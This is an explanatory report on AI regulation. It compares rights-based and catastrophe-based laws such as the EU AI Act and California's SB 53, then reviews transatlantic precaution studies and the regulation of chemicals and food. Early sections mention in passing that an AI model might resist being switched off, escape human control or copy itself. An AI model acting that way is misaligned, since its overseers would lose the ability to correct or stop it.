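# Rights-based and catastrophe-based AI regulation and the harms each misses

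## What are rights-based and catastrophe-based framings of AI regulation?

Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and several US states have focused their artificial intelligence (AI) rules on two main kinds of harm. Some rules address AI systems that may infringe people's legal rights. Others address rare events in which an AI model could help kill many people or act outside human control.

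Suppose a company releases a large language model, a program trained on a huge quantity of text to write, code and answer questions. A recruitment firm builds the model into software that ranks job applications. One regulator wants to know whether the software marks down women or older applicants, and whether rejected applicants can find out why. A second regulator asks the developer whether the same model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, carry out a cyberattack without supervision, or resist being switched off. Either regulator could clear the model while the other had good reason to act against it.

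In a **rights-based framing**, the regulatory test is whether an AI system infringes someone's legal rights, such as privacy, equal treatment or due process (fair procedure before an authority decides against you). In a **catastrophe-based framing**, the test is whether an AI model could contribute to a rare event that causes very large harm. This framing usually covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Both framings are simplifications, and some statutes contain a good deal of each.

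### Two laws, five points of comparison

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. It also lists a larger class of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts CVs, which carry heavier duties.

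California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers of these models must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and all developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

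| | Rights-based framing | Catastrophe-based framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Infringement of a person's right, even where the loss is small | Deaths, injuries or damage above a high floor |
| Trigger (the fact that brings the law into play) | A use, such as hiring or lending | A feature of the model or its developer, such as training computation or revenue |
| Moment of intervention | Before sale for that use, and again after a complaint | Before or at release, sometimes during internal use |
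| Evidence required | How the system treats people: records, error rates by group, reasons for a decision | What the model could do: capability tests and attempts to make it misbehave |
| Who can demand a remedy | In principle, the affected person | Usually a public authority |

The two framings differ most in what triggers regulation. Whether the recruitment software is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its "intended purpose", which *Article 3* ties to what the provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The underlying language model has no such purpose until somebody gives it one. SB 53 applies to the developer much earlier, once it has begun training a model that will cross the computing threshold, even if nobody has used the model yet. It does not cover a small program that ranks applicants badly, because training one takes far less computing power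 than the threshold.

When a regulator intervenes depends on what triggers the regulation. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a model is released. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Applicants and customers may not have dealt with such a model yet, so a regulator waiting for a complaint about the model's decisions would have nothing to investigate.

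A regulator focused on rights can examine harms that have already happened, but those harms can be hard to identify. One reason the European Commission gives for the AI Act is that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant. A regulator focused on catastrophes has few past events to study, so it has to rely on tests. *Recital 114* of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for evaluating the most capable models before they first go on the market, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behavior. In California, developers set their own thresholds for when a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, so much of the evidence comes from the companies being regulated.

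Rights-based and catastrophe-based laws differ less on remedies than the table suggests. Only California's Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public may report an incident but can't sue over it. The only private people who can sue under the act are employees responsible for safety risks, who can seek an injunction and recover legal fees if the developer retaliates against them for speaking up. Among rights-based laws, the AI Act lets people who suspect a breach complain to a national authority. But Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions gives individuals no way to sue and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general alone, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

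### Risk and fundamental rights

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose, hypothetically, that a ranking tool wrongly rejects 1% of a million applicants a year. That makes 10,000 wrongful rejections a year, more or less for certain. An accident that has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year, and would kill a million people, has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. This is a tail risk, a risk of low probability and very large harm. The expected toll is serious, but a regulator who watched for fifty years would have about a 99.5% chance of recording no deaths. The regulator will learn of the faulty ranking tool from complaints and incident statistics, if somebody collects them, but will almost certainly learn nothing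 from them about the accident until it happens.

Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity works well for tail risks but rather badly for fundamental rights, which a constitution or charter places above ordinary legislation. The EU's main list is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes privacy, non-discrimination and access to an effective remedy. An employer who uses software to screen applicants and turns down one woman because of her sex has infringed such a right, and cannot defend the decision by saying that the software treated a million other people well. Adding up expected harms would allow that defence. The opposite difficulty arises with a diffuse rights violation, which affects many people, few of whom notice it or could prove it, so nobody invokes the right even though it exists in law.

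The EU's AI Act combines both framings. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers a person's death and serious damage to property, as well as breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

### Weak and strong precaution

Precaution means regulating a risk before there is firm proof of harm, and a regulation is more precautionary the earlier and stricter it is. The precautionary principle makes precaution a general rule for governments, but people use the name for quite different rules. *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) reviews several versions and their implications.

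Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments adopted roughly this wording in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A regulator may still do nothing for other reasons, such as expense. A stronger version makes uncertainty itself a reason to act. Under the strongest, an activity stays forbidden until its proponents prove that it is acceptably safe. Critics of the strong version object that forbidding something can also cause harm, for instance by keeping a useful medicine off the market, and that a government applying the rule to every uncertain risk could hardly permit or forbid anything.

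How precautionary a law is and which harms it covers are separate questions. SB 53 covers catastrophic harms but satisfies only the weak version of precaution. California's legislature acted on a concern that advanced systems could have catastrophic capabilities, without waiting for a disaster, but developers don't need permission to release a model. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover harms such as unfair hiring, come closer to the strong version. The provider of a CV-sorting tool must show that the tool meets the requirements before selling it, although the provider usually does the assessment itself.

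### Blind spots and failures of enforcement

In this report, a blind spot is a harm that a law's own definitions and triggers exclude. One way to identify a blind spot is to imagine a regulator with unlimited staff, money and determination. If even that regulator could not use the law to address the harm, the law has a blind spot. If that regulator could act but the real one does not, the problem is enforcement. SB 53 has a blind spot for the rejected job applicant because a biased ranking does not count as a catastrophic risk, however determined the Attorney General is. Larger budgets and fines may fix weak enforcement, but fixing a blind spot requires new wording or another law.

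The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. Until then, a provider whose hiring tool discriminates is not bound by those duties. This is still not a blind spot, since the Act's definitions plainly include the tool.

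Colorado's legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI law before it took effect. The new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements center on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

A blind spot in one law does not mean the harm is unregulated, because another law may cover it. SB 53's duties, for example, add to those in other laws, so a job applicant in California can still rely on employment discrimination law.

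### Why the framings do not match the two continents

The rights-based and catastrophe-based framings do not divide neatly into European and American ones, though the best-known account of digital regulation can seem to suggest that they do. In it, the legal scholar Anu Bradford divides the digital world into three "empires": a market-driven United States, a state-driven China and a rights-driven European Union. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, she describes an American view that governments do not understand technology and should mostly leave it alone, and a European worry that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy or their users' fundamental rights. Her account, which she drew from a 2023 book, remains a common starting point. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* begins from it but also reports Wenlong Li's objection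 that such types miss the complexity inside each regime.

But Bradford's contrast concerns how far governments intervene in digital markets and for whose benefit, so "market-driven" doesn't mean "catastrophe-based". A government that trusted markets completely would pass neither rights-based nor catastrophe-based AI laws. SB 53, which California enacted two years after her book, therefore doesn't clearly fit any of her categories.

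Lawmakers in both the EU and US states draw on both framings. The EU AI Act has separate rules for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Its explanatory *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, offensive hacking, problems of control and models that copy themselves. Most of these would be familiar to a Californian safety official. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that US state legislators are working on employers' use of AI and chatbots' dealings with children as well as on preventing AI catastrophes.

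Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, also criticizes Bradford's picture. He compares what governments do rather than what they say about themselves, and finds the transatlantic contrast exaggerated. The US government has subsidized its technology industry for decades, most recently with about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for semiconductors, and in 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Huq also points out that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights names specific rights, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts systems by how much risk they pose. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, go further and argue that rights in EU technology law serve mainly as tools for managing risk.

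Huq concedes that Bradford is describing central tendencies, which a handful of counterexamples cannot refute. Her contrast may well hold up as a rough guide to privacy and social media law, but it is a poor guide to which AI harms a given law covers. American law on those harms is also still changing. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Congress passed that draft, the United States would gain a power over dangerous models that SB 53 lacks, but could lose state rules like Colorado's.

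## Has Europe been more precautionary than the United States?

Bradford's contrast between a rights-driven Europe and a market-driven United States resembles an older one from debates over health, safety and the environment. According to that older contrast, Europeans regulate new risks early while Americans wait for proof of harm. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, said roughly that in 1999 when he described Americans as allowing a product if nobody has proven a risk, and Europeans as refusing to authorize it if there is a chance of one. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, quotes Lamy as an example of the conventional wisdom and then disputes it. If Lamy were right, one might expect European AI law to be stricter than American law on every kind of harm, including catastrophes.

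### Vogel's thesis

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argues that the EU has replaced the United States as the more precautionary regulator. His article *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) summarizes his book of the same name. He says American standards were usually stricter and more precautionary between 1960 and 1990, for example on pesticides, car emissions and the approval of new drugs. Since about 1990, he says, the EU has usually been stricter, with examples including genetically modified crops, hormones in beef, climate change and REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Other scholars call this the "flip-flop" thesis.

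Vogel's explanation begins with public pressure. Since 1990, public alarm about unacceptable risks has been stronger and more frequent in Europe, while Americans have grown more satisfied with existing rules. Vogel also points to changes among politicians. Republicans and Democrats used to support new environmental rules together, and some of the largest expansions came under Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, but from the mid-1990s congressional Republicans strongly opposed such rules. EU leaders tied the growth of the single market to steadily higher standards, often with center-right support.

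The last part of his explanation concerns how much evidence a regulator needs. American agencies and courts increasingly demanded formal risk assessments, which guard against false positives (rules against things that turn out to be harmless). After several scandals that many people blamed on lax regulation, Europeans turned to the precautionary principle, which guards against false negatives (failures to regulate things that turn out to be harmful).

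### A random sample of 100 risks

Vogel relies on case studies he selected, and prominent disputes may not be typical. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this problem by sampling. They gathered every list of risks they could find in English-language sources since 1970, mostly academic studies of how people perceive danger. From the 11,992 entries, they dropped those about other regions, merged duplicates and removed items that no government could sensibly regulate, such as a friend failing to appreciate a gift. That left 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100 at random.

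For each of the 100, they looked up the law on both sides of the Atlantic for every year from 1970 through 2004. A year scored +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the evidence didn't settle the matter. Earliness needed no separate score, because whichever side regulated first held the lead until the other caught up. Two members of the team scored all the risks independently and then settled their differences by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 (none) to 3 (very high), which gives a weighted score:

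weighted score of a risk = average over 35 years of (yearly score × confidence ÷ 3)

Fabry and Garbasso's *The Reality of Precaution* (2014) reproduces the full list, in which burglary, one of the 100 risks, has a weighted score of −0.33. Hammitt and colleagues' published averages imply that the coders judged American law stricter in all 35 years, with an average confidence of 1 out of 3. The yearly scores therefore averaged −1 × 1/3, or −0.33. If the coders had been fully confident every year, burglary would have scored −1.

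An average over 35 years can hide a reversal. Suppose American rules on some risk were stricter for the first 20 years and European rules for the next 15, and each year was scored with full confidence, as −1 when American rules were stricter and +1 when European rules were. The average would be (−20 + 15) ÷ 35, or about −0.14, which looks like a slight, steady American lead. The trend therefore matters more to Vogel's thesis than the average.

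### Averages, trends and patterns

The overall average was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, neither significantly different from zero. Fabry and Garbasso report that, by weighted score, American rules were stricter for 36 risks and European rules for 31, with 21 ties and 12 risks that the coders could not score. American rules were stricter by the widest margin on sake (−0.67), and European rules on drinking and driving (0.83). Hammitt and colleagues also sorted the risks into 18 types, of which the sample covered 17. Differences were statistically significant for only three types: alcohol, tobacco and drugs; recreation; and, without the weights, pollution. The United States was stricter in all three.

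The trend gives Vogel some support. The average changed little until about 1990, then drifted toward Europe. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted score rose by 0.06 and the unweighted score by 0.12. A rise of 0.06 is equivalent to 3 risks in 100 moving from −1 to +1 while the other 97 stay the same. For risks with ecological effects, the rise was 0.19, about three times as large, which fits the prominence of climate, chemicals and modified crops among Vogel's examples. But when the team compared 2004 with 1989, the change was significant only by a loose test, and only without the confidence weights. They called it suggestive evidence of a slight trend.

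They also counted how many risks followed each pattern, using the unweighted scores:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 (12 of them because the team found no rules on either side) |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved toward greater European precaution | 21 (5 of them full reversals) |
| Moved toward greater American precaution | 14 (1 of them a full reversal) |
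| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

Only five risks in 100 show the literal flip-flop. This is a strict test of Vogel's claim, because a general shift toward Europe doesn't require every risk to change sides. A more lenient test counts all 35 risks that moved in either direction, 21 toward Europe and 14 toward the United States. If each risk had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. The data are therefore compatible with either a modest shift toward Europe or no shift.

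### What the scores leave out

The coders compared laws as enacted and did not check compliance, so an unenforced strict rule received the same +1 or −1 as an enforced one. They also did not record how much stricter one side's rule was, so a slightly stricter rule counted as much as a far stricter one.

For the United States, Hammitt and colleagues generally used federal law, but switched to state law where a state had acted earlier or more strictly. For Europe, they searched EU law and also tried to find the most precautionary country. Vogel compares US federal rules with EU rules, and treats stricter state rules, above all California's, as partly a response to federal paralysis. This difference in method may explain some of his disagreement with Hammitt and colleagues. By their convention, SB 53 would count as American precaution, whatever Congress does.

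The measurements are rough compared with the effect they are meant to detect. Before the two coders conferred, their weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, which is more than the shift of 0.06. Their unweighted scores differed by 0.11, in large part because one coder entered a tie and the other an American lead when the team knew the American rules well but the European ones poorly. Both coders' scores showed the same drift after 1990. But older European rules were harder for a team in the United States to find, which could have exaggerated American strictness in the 1970s and produced some of the later shift. Entering a tie whenever information ran out biases the scores the other way, toward finding no difference.

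Every risk has equal weight, so snowboarding counts as much as nuclear weapons tests. Some entries also overlap. Roller coasters, amusement park rides, and circuses and theme parks appear as three risks with identical scores of −0.26, and four entries on genetic engineering all score 0.29. The sample therefore holds fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not detect whether one side was consistently stricter on large risks and the other on small ones. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in catastrophes, because a single tail risk may matter more than all the other risks on the list combined.

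The study is even less useful on rights. Hammitt and colleagues looked for environmental, health and safety risks, and classified each by whether it could damage ecosystems, cause illness or cause injury. About 2% of the 2,878 risks fitted none of these categories, including burglary and "social/ethical/cultural impacts of technology". Both were in the random sample. The second is the closest entry to today's concerns about AI and rights, but the coders could not score it, so it was averaged in as a tie. Parity on physical and ecological harm is not evidence of parity on privacy or discrimination. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, Fabry and Garbasso considered it an open question whether Europe or the United States better protected personal data. They noted that few countries subject national security investigations to as much judicial and legislative control as the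 United States does.

### The argument between the two camps

The sample became one chapter of *The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Peter Sand. Its 27 European and American contributors added about a dozen case studies. They concluded that Europe and the United States had been about equally precautionary overall, each choosing particular risks to worry about. Vogel's book came out a year later, and a journal symposium reviewed the two together. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) replied to the reviewers.

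The two books reach the same verdict on nearly every case they both cover, with mad cow disease the exception. Both find that Europe has been more precautionary than the United States since 1990 on chemicals, climate change and genetically modified food. Both also reject the idea that Americans and Europeans have fixed national attitudes to risk. They disagree about whether Vogel's cases are typical.

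Even so, several reviewers preferred Vogel's account. Adam Burgess and Bill Durodié complained that the 2011 book focused on details and missed the overall pattern. Burgess granted that it had the better evidence, but thought European precaution was largely about identity and symbolic politics, which Vogel's account captured. Jane Winn found Vogel's account matched her impressions from living in Europe and studying the internet and electronic commerce.

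In reply, Wiener and colleagues distinguished what governments declare from what they enact. They had studied actual policies to find out whether the rhetoric was accurate, and they argued that a feeling that Europe is more precautionary could not outweigh a representative sample. That answers Burgess fairly well, but I think it is less effective against Winn. Internet law lies mostly outside the health, safety and ecological risks in the sample, so her impression of digital regulation could be right even if the sample is accurate for the risks it covers.

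Vogel defended his claim by saying that it covers only important risks that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues then rechecked their sample of 100 risks and judged, in a preliminary coding, that businesses cause at least 80 of them, directly or indirectly. All five full reversals toward Europe fall within those 80, which raises their share from 5% to about 6%.

The relative importance of the risks is harder to settle. Wiener and colleagues point out that since 1990 the United States has been more precautionary than Europe about tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the deadliest risks in either book. They concede that the reverse is true of climate change. They also argue that for Vogel's claim to hold, the few risks behind the European trend would have to matter many times more than all the others, which they find highly implausible. But neither camp has weighted the sample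 by deaths or damage, and harms can differ in size by a factor of thousands, so the objection remains open.

### Competing explanations

Any explanation has to account for both the overall similarity between Europe and the United States and their large differences on particular risks. Wiener and Rogers tested five kinds of explanation, including the possibility that each government tailors its rules to local conditions, and found none sufficient.

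Political institutions may explain some of the difference. Proportional representation helps green parties enter European governing coalitions, whereas American elections favor two large parties. But Hammitt and colleagues' scores moved toward greater American precaution during the 1980s, under Ronald Reagan, whose administration is not known for strict environmental rules. The later polarization of Congress fits Vogel's timing better, and Hammitt and colleagues suggest that it may have slowed new American legislation after 1990.

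Legal systems differ in how easily victims can sue. If American companies expect large damages after an accident, regulators may have less need to act beforehand. But companies that fear lawsuits may also ask legislators for one clear national rule, which would produce more regulation in advance. Fabry and Garbasso point out that such arguments predict a general level of precaution, so they cannot explain why Americans were stricter about smoking and Europeans about genetically modified food.

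The dates do not fit Vogel's point about standards of evidence. As Wiener recounts, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the workplace safety agency must show a "significant risk" before regulating. Presidents Carter and Reagan also ordered agencies to assess the costs and benefits of new rules at least a decade before the supposed turning point. The EU adopted similar assessments from 2001, when Vogel's thesis implies it was becoming less concerned with such tests.

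Trade protection probably explains part of some food disputes. According to Wiener and Rogers, Europeans who opposed a hormone that raises milk yields were partly worried that small farms could not compete. Trade protection is a poor explanation for rules on drinking and driving, because no foreign producer stands to lose from them.

Risk perception better explains the differences between particular risks. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and news coverage then spreads the alarm. Canadians rated the respiratory disease SARS a greater risk than terrorism, while Americans did the reverse. This explanation resembles Vogel's idea of public alarm, but he uses it to explain a general shift, while his opponents use it to explain scattered differences. It is much easier to apply once everyone knows which crisis caught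 the public's attention than to use for prediction.

Wiener and his co-editors add that the two systems borrow from each other, a process they call hybridization. The EU modeled its carbon market on American trading in sulfur dioxide permits and adopted regulatory impact assessment after the United States did. Vogel describes borrowing in the other direction, with California and other states adopting rules like the EU's and global firms applying European standards to products they sell in America. Where such borrowing is common, it makes little sense to treat European and American regulation as separate styles.

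### Later studies

The yearly scores stop in 2004, two years before REACH, and no one appears to have extended them. The International Risk Governance Council's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), first prepared for the European Parliament, is the fullest later comparison. It covers food, cars, chemicals and medicines, and again finds overall parity with differences in both directions. But it relies on the same sample of 100 risks for the general trend, so it updates the evidence on four sectors without replicating the original study.

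*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Environmental Risk Regulation*, by Jianhua Xu and Jonathan Wiener in The Regulatory Review, describes a similar comparison of the United States and China. They and a colleague compared the two countries' written rules on 45 randomly chosen environmental risks as of January 2017. American rules were stricter on 27 risks and Chinese rules on 13, with 5 ties, but the overall score showed American rules to be stricter by only 0.06, where zero means equal strictness. Xu and Wiener read this as evidence against broad national styles of regulation. It could equally reflect the limits of comparing laws on paper, since they did not measure enforcement in either country.

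Some legal scholars still find a transatlantic contrast useful. *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks* (Leonelli, 2022) analyzes the two systems using two ideal models, one based on scientific evidence and the other on which risks a society finds acceptable. These models describe how regulators justify their decisions, and two regulators could reason quite differently yet be strict equally often. Swedlow, Erdal and colleagues may provide a broader test. In *Constructing a Collaborative Research Platform*, they are preparing to study a representative sample of risks in the United States, Europe and China. So far they have reported pilot studies and preliminary rankings of how large each risk is and how much effort regulators devote to it.

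## What did precaution in chemicals, food and climate miss?

Two governments can be equally precautionary and both miss the same harm. Scores like those from the 100-risk sample record which government regulated first and more strictly, not whether the rules covered the damage people later suffered. Case histories are more useful for that, and chemicals, food and climate have some of the longest.

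### Asbestos and untested chemicals

In 1976 the US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The act let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new tests. EPA could order a company to test one of them, but generally had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people came into contact with it, which was hard without data. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that since 1976 EPA had made companies test fewer than 200 chemicals and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

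One of the five was asbestos, a mineral fiber that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1989, after about ten years of work, EPA ordered a phased ban on nearly all asbestos products. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. TSCA then required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and the court held that EPA had weighed the costs and benefits of only two options, a ban and no further regulation.

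The judges also thought the ban saved too few lives for its cost. EPA itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would cost at least $128 million and save about three lives. But EPA had counted only the lives saved over the next 13 years and treated later ones as an unquantified benefit, which made little sense for diseases that take decades to appear. The court refused to uphold the rule on the basis of those unquantified lives. It also faulted EPA for not studying whether the substitutes for asbestos were themselves toxic. Critics of precaution have since made this objection much more broadly.

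The asbestos ban failed for lack of proof. TSCA's definitions covered asbestos, and an EPA with unlimited money could have estimated the cost of every option, so this was not a blind spot. The untested chemicals were closer to a blind spot, because the act made it difficult to collect the evidence the EPA needed to use its main powers.

In 2016 Congress amended TSCA with support from both parties and removed the "least burdensome" test. EPA must now judge, without considering costs, whether a risk is unreasonable. It must also review existing chemicals in order of priority and reach a finding on each new chemical before anyone can sell it.

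The EU had a similar backlog. Until 2007 its law required tests for chemicals that first came on the market after September 1981, but largely exempted about 100,000 older ones. REACH, the regulation that replaced it, applies one rule to old and new substances, "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more required at higher tonnages. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances. Registration makes the company responsible for providing information, but it is not approval, and a registered substance can stay on sale until the authorities find a reason to restrict it.

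### PFAS, substitutes and mixtures

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers use in nonstick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. They break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals".

DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, in West Virginia in the 1950s, so it was among the chemicals that TSCA left on the market. The public learned of its dangers mainly because Wilbur Tennant's cattle, which grazed next to a DuPont landfill, were dying. Tennant hired the lawyer Robert Bilott, who sued in 1999 and obtained the company's internal research. A later settlement paid for a panel of epidemiologists to study about 69,000 local residents. By 2012 the panel had reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. Weak enforcement was part of the problem. In 2005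 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information TSCA required it to report.

DuPont, and later its spin-off Chemours, replaced PFOA with another PFAS known as GenX. EPA reviewed GenX as a new chemical and in 2009 allowed its production on condition that the company capture nearly all of it. *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances* (Sun et al., 2016) reported GenX in the Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington, North Carolina. Most residents first heard of it from the local newspaper in 2017. Chemours said the GenX in the river was a byproduct of a different process, which EPA's conditions did not cover. In Europe, the manufacturer registered GenX under REACH and submitted data on it, but the EU did not list it as a substance of very high concern until 2019.

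Both TSCA and REACH allow regulators to restrict a group of related chemicals, which can include substitutes. But regulators have mostly acted on one substance at a time, and a manufacturer can usually change a molecule faster than an agency can assess it.

Mixtures are a harder problem. Regulators usually set a limit for each substance as if people encountered it alone. Suppose tap water contains 6 parts per trillion of each of two PFAS, called PFHxS and PFNA, and the limit for each is 10. The water passes. In 2024 EPA adopted an additional test for mixtures of four PFAS in drinking water, which divides each concentration by a health-based level and adds the results:

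hazard index = PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + GenX/10 + PFBS/2,000

The water in the example scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, above the maximum of 1, so it fails. In May 2025 the EPA announced that it intended to withdraw this test and the separate limits for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX.

REACH does not deal with such accidental combinations either. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) reports that European scientists have called for a "mixture allocation factor" in EU chemical safety rules. They compare total exposure to a cup that several substances fill together, an idea the EPA first developed for pesticides, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026). A regulator could apply the factor by dividing each substance's permitted exposure by a fixed number, so that no single substance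 could fill the cup. This would be much cheaper than testing every combination, but it would also tighten the limits on substances that rarely occur together.

### US and EU chemicals law in late 2026

EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main commercial form of asbestos, in March 2024. According to Gelman (2026) in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the ban covers the import and use of chrysotile in products such as gaskets and vehicle brakes, with phase-outs of months to years. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one. Engelhardt (2026) explained for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had shown standing, the concrete injury a party needs to sue. The court therefore never decided whether the ban was lawful.

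Some of those challengers wanted a stricter ban, and they failed for reasons that matter for any harm spread over many people. Gelman recounts that a steelworkers' union described thousands of workers who handle asbestos gaskets but never identified one of them. Firefighters cited federal data showing that they have twice the general population's rate of mesothelioma, but the court still considered their claim of increased risk too speculative.

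Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had thrown out EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. *Assessment of Methylene Chloride–Related Fatalities* (Hoang and colleagues, 2021) counted 85 deaths from the solvent in the United States between 1980 and 2018. The rule had banned 40 of its 53 uses and strictly controlled the rest, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and said that its decisions under TSCA must rest on "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than the one that governs most agencies. Congress removed the requirement that defeated the first asbestos ban, but EPA must still meet this demanding standard of proof, and no court has yet applied it to the second asbestos ban.

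Pressure on TSCA is also coming from Congress. More than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates have urged the Senate not to weaken the act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Borst's *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Senate rejected a bill to stop another delay in manufacturers' reporting on PFAS. EPA has had more success under the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of polluted sites. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld its decision to list the two most common PFAS as hazardous under that law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules*.

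European chemicals law has been more stable, but its expansion has slowed. In 2023, five European governments proposed restricting the whole PFAS family at once, which would largely deal with substitutes, but the EU is still assessing the proposal. An announcement in the European Parliament's environment committee in April 2026 left it unclear whether a mixture factor was still on the Commission's agenda, according to *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026). In June, EU negotiators agreed to simplify the rules on cosmetics, fertilizers and chemical labels, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026). In August, The Brussels Times reported that nobody expected major changes to REACH soon.

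### Hormones in beef and mad cow disease

European governments began restricting growth hormones in livestock after a scandal around 1980, when inspectors in Italy found a synthetic estrogen in baby food made from veal. By the end of the decade the European Community had banned the use of hormones to fatten cattle and the import of meat from treated cattle. The ban that the United States and Canada challenged at the World Trade Organization (WTO) covered three natural hormones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate). Fabry and Garbasso describe all six as forms of bovine somatotropin, but that is a different hormone, given to dairy cows to raise milk yields.

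The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban in 1998, in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products*. It accepted that a government may choose a high level of protection and rely on a respected minority of scientists. But it held that the precautionary principle did not release the EU from its treaty duty to base food safety measures on a risk assessment. Most of the studies the EU submitted found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. It submitted almost nothing on melengestrol acetate, one of the banned hormones. The EU kept the ban anyway, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate with tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year.

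George Lucier, a scientist who advised the WTO panel, estimated that of every million women then alive in Europe and North America, about 110,000 would develop breast cancer, and perhaps one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. Roughly 190 million women lived in the EU at the time, so the estimate implies about 190 such cases among some 21 million, too few for any health survey to detect. The Appellate Body gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not based it on specific studies of hormone residues in meat.

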